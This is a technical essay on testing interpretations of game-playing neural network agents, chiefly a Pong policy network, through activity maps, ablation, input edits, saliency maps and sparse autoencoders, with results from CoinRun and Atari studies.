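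If Karpathy's Pong program used a bilinear layer without biases, the agent would be exactly as likely to move up for a ball going from A to B as for one going from B to A. Reversing the ball's movement swaps the pixels it enters with those it leaves, which turns the input x into −x. The layer's outputs are quadratic in x, so they stay the same. Biases fix this by adding terms that change sign with x. Pearce and colleagues treat biases as weights on an extra input that is always 1.

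Even with bilinear layers, Oozeer and colleagues had significant trouble interpreting the maze agent without data. The inputs that most strongly activated an eigenvector also tended to be uninformative. They needed a probe trained on labelled mazes to find the cheese filters.

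## Checking a reading against play and by intervention

Recorded games show whether a neuron fires when its weight picture suggests it should, but not whether the firing affects the agent's play. Testing that requires switching the neuron off or changing what is on the screen.

### Mapping activity by ball position

For every frame, the recording should contain the input, each neuron's pre-activation, P(UP), and the positions of the ball and both paddles. A short script can find these positions from the screen, and comparing two frames gives the ball's direction. An activity map shows a neuron's mean activity for each ball position, with a separate map for each direction of travel.

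The number of frames limits how fine the map can be. At about 1,000 observations per game, 50 games give 50,000 frames, or about two for each combination of the 6,400 positions and four diagonal directions. Squares of 4 × 4 pixels get about 31 frames for each direction, but they would average out stripes one or two columns wide, which is how far the ball moves between observations at JAXAtari's starting speed. It makes sense to use the coarse map to find where the neuron is active, then plot its activity against distance along the suspected path, using only frames in which the ball travels along that path.

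A map can still mislead about the cause of a neuron's activity. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so a neuron that responds only to that paddle will also seem to prefer certain ball positions. In the first layer, the paddle's contribution can be separated exactly from the ball's, because the pre-activation is a sum over pixels. Suppose the sum on one frame is 0.32, with 0.05 from the ball's pixels and 0.27 from the opponent's paddle. On that frame the neuron is responding mostly to the paddle, even if its map shows a diagonal.

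The claim worth testing is that the ball's pixels along one line account for nearly all of the neuron's strong firing. Checking that all the products of weights and pixels add up to the recorded pre-activation gives no evidence for a reading, because they always do unless the code has a mistake.

### What would refute a striped reading

Suppose a neuron's weights form stripes of +0.08 and −0.08 along a line, with speckle of about 0.0125 everywhere else. The ball covers two pixels, and each step moves it from one stripe to the next. The weights predict the following.

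| What the ball does | Predicted pre-activation |
|---|---|
| Steps along the line from black to white | 0.32 |
| Steps along the line from white to black | −0.32, so the neuron is off |
| Crosses the line, landing on a white stripe | 0.16 as it arrives |
| Crosses the line, landing on a black stripe | 0.16 as it leaves |
| Moves elsewhere | Typically within 0.025 of zero |

A neuron that fits the reading perfectly could still have most of its activity when the ball is not travelling along the line, so the share of activity on the line is not a reliable test. If the ball follows the line on 4% of frames, the neuron's average activity on those frames is 0.16, while the speckle alone produces an average of about 0.01 on the other 96%. Only 40% of the total activity then occurs on the line, because the weak firing is spread over so many more frames.

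It is better to count strong firings. A cutoff of 0.24 separates a ball moving along the line from one that crosses it. Before looking at the recording, the reader could write down that the reading fails if any of these turns out to be true:

- Fewer than 80% of the firings above 0.24 happen while the ball is travelling along the line.
- The neuron stays below 0.24 on more than 20% of the ball's steps from black to white.
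- On frames with strong firing, the ball's pixels contribute less than half of the sum.
- The neuron's total activity along the line is more than twice as high in one direction as in the other.

The last condition follows from the symmetry of stripes, which respond equally to both directions over a full cycle. A large difference would mean that something else, probably a paddle, is contributing. The exact percentages are a matter of judgement, but choosing them after the test would make it easy to justify a bad reading.

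If the ball follows the line only a few times in 50 games, there is too little data to test the reading, and the neuron probably doesn't matter much to the agent's play. As a control, the reader can shuffle the weights in the row and run the same frames through the shuffled row. The ball alone should then almost never push the sum above 0.24, because that takes at least three strong weights under a single step.

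### Neurons grouped by action

Phon-Amnuaisuk made a recording that could have supported such a test. He froze the weights of an agent that could beat the built-in player, ran it for 50,000 steps, and stored the hidden neurons' activity and the action at each step. He reports that training had sorted all the hidden neurons into three sets, one each for the actions still, up and down. He then split the activity patterns for each action into five clusters using k-means, which divides data into a chosen number of clusters. He did this for networks with 200 and 400 hidden neurons and considers the clear grouping biologically plausible.

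The grouping is weaker evidence than it sounds. Barring exact ties, every neuron is most active on average during one of the three actions, so even an untrained network's neurons could be sorted into the same three sets. Phon-Amnuaisuk doesn't explain how he assigned neurons to sets and doesn't describe recording from an untrained network. The five clusters also aren't evidence of five natural types, because k-means finds as many clusters as the user requests.

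Grouping neurons by the action the agent takes while they are active can put a neuron in the set for an action whose score it lowers. Suppose a neuron lowers the score for up by 0.4 whenever it fires, but other neurons raise that score by 2.0 on the same frames. The agent usually moves up while this neuron is active, so it would be placed in the "up" set. Checking its output weights would reveal the mistake.

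The analysis also leaves out the ball, so the claim that the weight pictures show ball trajectories remains untested. Sorting the same 50,000 steps by ball position would have tested it.

### The inputs that excite a unit most

Instead of averaging, one can look at the inputs that make a unit respond most strongly. The Atari Model Zoo includes a tool for this, which Such and colleagues call an image-patch finder. It works in four steps:

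1. Run observations from the agent's play through the network and store the chosen kernel's outputs at every position.
2. Rank the observations by the single highest output in each.
3. Note where on the screen that output occurred.
4. Cut out the part of the observation that the kernel covered there.

The third step showed that one Seaquest kernel always responds most strongly at the same place. Such and colleagues report that some first-layer kernels of this kind detect the edges of the screen. This kernel and the one that responds to blinking objects come from the same Rainbow agent, with three patches shown for each.

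Three patches are very few, especially since successive frames are so similar that all the top patches could come from one moment. Allowing only one patch per rally or per life would prevent this. It would also help to show patches that the kernel responds to moderately, and patches that contain a blinking object but get no response. Without those, a reader can't tell whether the kernel detects blinking in general or one particular blinking object.

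Such and colleagues checked one reading with two tools. They noticed a unit in the third convolutional layer that seemed to follow the submarine in a video of an agent's activity, and they used the patch finder to confirm that submarines excited it most. They found no such specialised unit in the evolved agents. But the video and the patch finder use the same kind of data, so their agreement doesn't rule out that the unit responds to something that usually accompanies the submarine.

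Researchers studying the CoinRun agent adapted the method to a game in which objects appear only in certain parts of the screen. For each position, they showed the observation with the strongest response there, limiting how often the same observation could appear. For the coin-detecting feature, the left half of the resulting picture was almost empty because coins never appear there. The exception was the white speed square in the top left corner, which a ranking over the whole screen could easily have missed.

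For a fully connected Pong neuron, the same idea means finding the frame with the strongest response for each ball position. Comparing these responses with the activity map would show positions where the neuron is usually inactive but occasionally fires strongly, perhaps because of a paddle.

### Averages over random inputs

Neuroscientists often can't see a cell's connections, so they show an animal random patterns and average the ones that make the cell fire. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) applied this method to image classifiers. They fed one million random patterns to each network and averaged them, weighting each pattern by a unit's response. For first-layer units, the averages matched the kernels' weights.

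For a ReLU neuron without a bias, this has to happen. If every pixel is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance s², then

average of (activity × input) = ½ · s² · w,

so the average is a scaled copy of the weight row w. For an untrained row in Karpathy's network, a million inputs would make a typical weight stand out from the sampling error by a factor of about nine. Since anyone with the network's file can read the weights directly, the main use of this exercise is to catch mistakes. If the average doesn't match the picture, the reader has probably mixed up the rows or the order of the pixels.

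Random inputs are also very different from the frames an agent sees in play. All 6,400 pixels of a random frame are nonzero, whereas the ball changes only four pixels of a difference frame and the paddles a few more. For noise with variance 1, a row with a norm of 1 typically gives a sum of about 1, which is three times the striped neuron's response to a ball on its path. The noise also contains no moving objects, so testing with it doesn't measure how often the neuron fires in play.

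Borji and Lin note that the simple average is unbiased only if the inputs vary equally in every direction, which game frames do not. Their corrected version is an ordinary linear regression of the neuron's response on the inputs. For visited frames, the regression has no unique solution, because a pixel that never changes could have any weight. Choosing the smallest weights that fit the recorded pre-activations gives a unique solution. It also sets the weights of unused pixels to zero and removes any other weight pattern that has no effect on those pre-activations. This gives a cleaner picture of the same neuron without any retraining.

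Averages can also show what leads a whole network to choose a certain output. Borji and Lin averaged the random images that a digit classifier assigned to each digit. Most of the averages looked like the digits when the classifier was a convolutional network, but not when it was logistic regression, a much simpler classifier. They then used the averages as templates to classify real digits. The logistic regression templates were right 47.6% of the time, compared with 25.8% for the more recognisable ones from the convolutional network.

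### Untrained networks as a baseline

Even an untrained Pong neuron's activity map will show a pattern. The ball passes over different random weights as it moves, so the neuron fires only at some ball positions. The activity is weak, but the map may look convincing if it has its own colour scale. A fair comparison runs the trained agent's recorded frames through both networks. If each network played its own games, the maps would also differ because the untrained network plays poorly, which changes where the ball appears.

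*Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* reports that, in its robot-arm task, the untrained network that received compressed codes grouped situations by reward. It did so with four ways of choosing the random weights, two of them deliberately unusual. Someone who plotted only the trained network would naturally have attributed this grouping to training.

The researchers also fed random data to the networks as a control. Their plots show the activity of the last 64 units before the outputs, not of first-layer neurons, but the same two controls would work for a Pong network. The plots also showed that, in a harder version of the task, a network that received images ended up with the same hidden activity for every input, so it could no longer tell situations apart.

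### Switching a neuron off

The simplest form of ablation sets a neuron's weight row to zero (along with its bias, if it has one), which removes the neuron from the network. In Karpathy's network, one can calculate the immediate effect from the recorded activity. Removing a neuron with activity h and output weight u changes the log-odds of UP by −u·h. If h is 0.32 and u is −0.4, P(UP) rises from 0.50 to 0.53, or from 0.05 to 0.056. In a deeper network, one has to run the recorded frames through the altered network to find the change.

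Measuring the effect on the score requires new games, because a different move changes the frames that follow. This can take many games because scores vary so much. If their standard deviation is 5 points, a one-point difference is twice its standard error after about 200 games with the neuron and 200 without. Counting misses separately for each ball path is more sensitive and tests the reading more directly. If the striped neuron helps the agent return balls on its line, removing it should cause more misses on that line and few elsewhere.

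A drop in score after removing a neuron is poor evidence for the reading on its own. If a neuron fires at 1.0 on almost every frame and has an output weight of −0.4, removing it raises the log-odds of UP by 0.4 nearly all the time. That could worsen the agent's play even if the neuron's activity had nothing to do with the ball. Replacing the activity with its average avoids this problem because it keeps the neuron's average contribution and removes only the variation. Removing a different neuron with a similar average contribution but no visible line is another useful comparison.

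If removing the neuron changes nothing, it may still be doing what the reader thinks. Other neurons may respond to the same path strongly enough to produce the right move without it. So it's worth removing all the neurons with lines along that path at once, including those with black and white reversed, before concluding that the path doesn't matter.

Nobody appears to have published an ablation of individual first-layer neurons in a game-playing policy network. In the closest experiment, Borji and Lin raised and lowered the biases in each layer of a digit classifier in proportion to the units' activity. Raising them in the last layer made the network more likely to choose the target digit. In the first convolutional layer, either change almost always reduced accuracy for all digits. They suggest that this is because all digits share the first layer's features. The same could well be true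 of convolutional game agents. In a fully connected Pong network, where each neuron responds to its own places on the screen, removing one might do more specific damage.

### Editing the CoinRun agent

The best test of this kind in a game agent comes from the CoinRun researchers. They wanted to make the agent blind to one kind of object without changing anything else. Each feature they had found corresponds to a direction v across the 32 channels of the third convolutional layer. They multiplied the next layer's weights by

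P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²,

which removes the part of the activity that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. Because each direction nearly coincided with a single channel, this was almost the same as deleting the next layer's connections to that channel.

They made one edited agent for buzzsaws and another for enemies moving left. They tested each on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent had hit when it failed. The table gives the percentage of levels lost to each cause.

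| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The first edit raised the number of levels lost to buzzsaws from 37 to 1,276, while losses to enemies hardly changed. This is much stronger evidence than a general drop in performance would be, because the researchers had predicted which failures would increase. The second edit also increased collisions with enemies moving right. This may be because an agent that overlooks an enemy moving left can still hit it after it turns around.

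The last row gives an upper limit for comparison. Removing the feature produced only 39% of the increase that invisible buzzsaws did, so the agent must have other ways to detect them. Repeating the procedure raised this figure to about 50% at most before other abilities suffered. An agent has many frames in which to notice an approaching buzzsaw, and detecting it in only some of them may be enough to avoid it, so the 39% figure isn't the share of buzzsaws that the agent overlooked.

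This also applies to Pong. Even if removing a striped neuron causes the predicted misses, the reader still needs to compare them with the misses that occur when the ball is invisible on that path to judge how much of the agent's response depends on the neuron.

### Changing what is on the screen

Editing the input tests a reading without changing the network. Moving the ball from a neuron's line to a parallel one should silence the neuron, while erasing the opponent's paddle should barely affect it. If Neuwirth and Riley were right that their agent used the opponent's paddle as a clue to the ball's position, erasing the paddle should change that agent's action probabilities considerably.

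With difference frames, the edit has to be made to both screens before the subtraction. Erasing the ball only from the current screen leaves its old pixels as −1, so the input shows a ball that has just vanished. The striped neuron's response to a ball vanishing from a black stripe is 0.16, half its normal response. Erasing a paddle that isn't moving has no effect, because the subtraction already removes it.

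Edits can also change more than intended. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, distinguish three kinds of edit. A distortion, such as added noise, changes pixels but not the state of the game. A semantics-preserving edit, such as mirroring the screen, changes the game's state but keeps the concept under study. A "fat-hand" edit accidentally changes the concept as well. Moving the ball to another path in Pong could be a fat-hand edit, because it may also change how soon the ball reaches the paddle. To avoid this, one can move the ball straight up or down and keep its speed and direction.

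### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of the screen that affect an agent's decision most. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. In Karpathy's network, the gradient of the log-odds on a given frame is

Σ uᵢ · wᵢ, summed over the neurons that fire on that frame.

The map is therefore a weighted sum of the firing neurons' weight pictures, so it includes their speckle. It shows where a change would matter, even at pixels where nothing is happening.

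Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps hard to read and blurred small parts of the screen instead. If I is the frame, A is a blurred copy, and M is a smooth spot centred on the chosen point, the altered frame and the saliency of that point are

I′ = I · (1 − M) + A · M

S = ½ · ‖ℓ(I) − ℓ(I′)‖²,

where ℓ stands for the action scores before the network turns them into probabilities. They computed S at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurred versions of an 80 × 80 frame. Because S squares the change, the map doesn't show whether blurring the ball makes UP more or less likely.

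Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. From saliency maps, they concluded that the agent had learned a precise sequence of moves that worked because the game was predictable. As the ball approached, almost nothing mattered except the agent's own paddle, and after the winning shot, almost nothing but the ball did. From watching the agent play, they had earlier thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high.

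The agent may still have needed the ball. It had a memory, and the method blurs only the current frame, so the agent could have retained information about the ball from earlier frames. In a preliminary test, shrinking the contents of the memory by 1% affected the Pong agent most just before the ball reached its paddle. The researchers acknowledge that the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. Karpathy's network has no memory, so its saliency maps would be easier to interpret in this respect.

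Greydanus and colleagues also tested their method on agents whose strategy they partly knew. They trained agents to copy an expert and added pixels at the top of the screen that showed the expert's most likely move. For control agents, those pixels had random values. Both kinds of agent played at least as well as people and looked the same while playing, but the saliency maps clearly distinguished them in all three games. In a survey of 31 students, the share who correctly judged the control agent in Breakout to have the more robust strategy rose from 35.5% to 58.1% after they saw the maps. This is good evidence that the maps can show which parts of the screen an agent uses, at least when the difference is large.

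How the agent uses those parts is harder to establish. In a survey of 90 papers, Atrey and colleagues found saliency maps cited as evidence for 46 claims about agents. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations themselves by changing the game state for agents trained on Breakout and Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man.

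In Breakout, a gap in the wall of bricks had high saliency, which might suggest that the agent aims at gaps. When researchers moved the bricks sideways, the saliency didn't move with the gap in the way this explanation predicts. This counts against a general ability to aim at gaps, but the agent may still have learned to aim at a gap in one particular place.

In Amidar, saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. The researchers replaced the score with a fixed number, random numbers, a countdown or occasional zeros. All four changes made the agent play worse, by different amounts, yet the score's saliency stayed much the same. The maps correctly showed that the score affected the agent's play, but not how changing it would alter that play.

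Measurements over 1,000 frames didn't support another impression, that enemies near the player were more salient than distant ones. The correlation between distance and saliency was statistically significant for two of the five enemies, but positive for one and negative for the other. When the researchers intervened to move the enemies, all five correlations were close to zero.

Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to find hypotheses and experiments to test them. They suggest stating each hypothesis as a salient concept, a representation the agent has learned, and the resulting behaviour. Hypotheses drawn from weight pictures could take the same form. For example, a neuron's strong weights lie along a line, so it responds to balls on that line, which makes the agent move down more often when the ball is there. An activity map tests whether the neuron responds to those balls,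 and ablation tests whether the neuron's response affects how often the agent moves down.

### Features spread over several neurons

All of these tests can fail if the neuron is the wrong unit to study. In *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, Annasamy and Sycara (2018) changed the network itself by adding attention, a memory, and internal codes that the network can turn back into images. Their agent could match leading methods in training, but they describe its features as "extremely shallow". Tests on unfamiliar examples showed that it easily overfitted to its training sequences, so an architecture built for interpretation doesn't necessarily prevent a poor strategy, though it can reveal one.

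A sparse autoencoder leaves the agent unchanged and looks for features in its recorded activity. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies one to an agent that plays GOHR, a puzzle game with hidden rules. With h as the agent's recorded activity, z as the features and ℓ as the action scores, training minimises

‖decoded z − h‖² + β · (sum of the features) + 0.1 · ‖scores predicted from z − ℓ‖².

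The first term makes the features reproduce the activity, the second keeps most of them near zero, and the third favours features that help predict the agent's action. Because of the third term, finding that the features are related to actions is only weak evidence about how the agent organises its decisions, and ablating a feature would be a better test.

*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) studies robot policies that take images and language as input. It limits the autoencoder's features differently, keeping only the 64 most active of 2,048 at each step. The researchers trained the autoencoder on 500 rollouts to look for patterns that go with success or failure. An autoencoder needs no labels, unlike the probes that Oozeer and colleagues used on their maze agent, which needed thousands of mazes labelled with the cheese's location. However, someone still has to work out what each of the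 autoencoder's features means.

An autoencoder may not find whole ball paths in Karpathy's network. Two neurons with opposite stripes along the same line fire on different frames, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder processes each frame separately. It would therefore be unlikely to combine them into one feature, even though together they follow a single ball. Grouping neurons by their activity over several successive frames would suit this case better.
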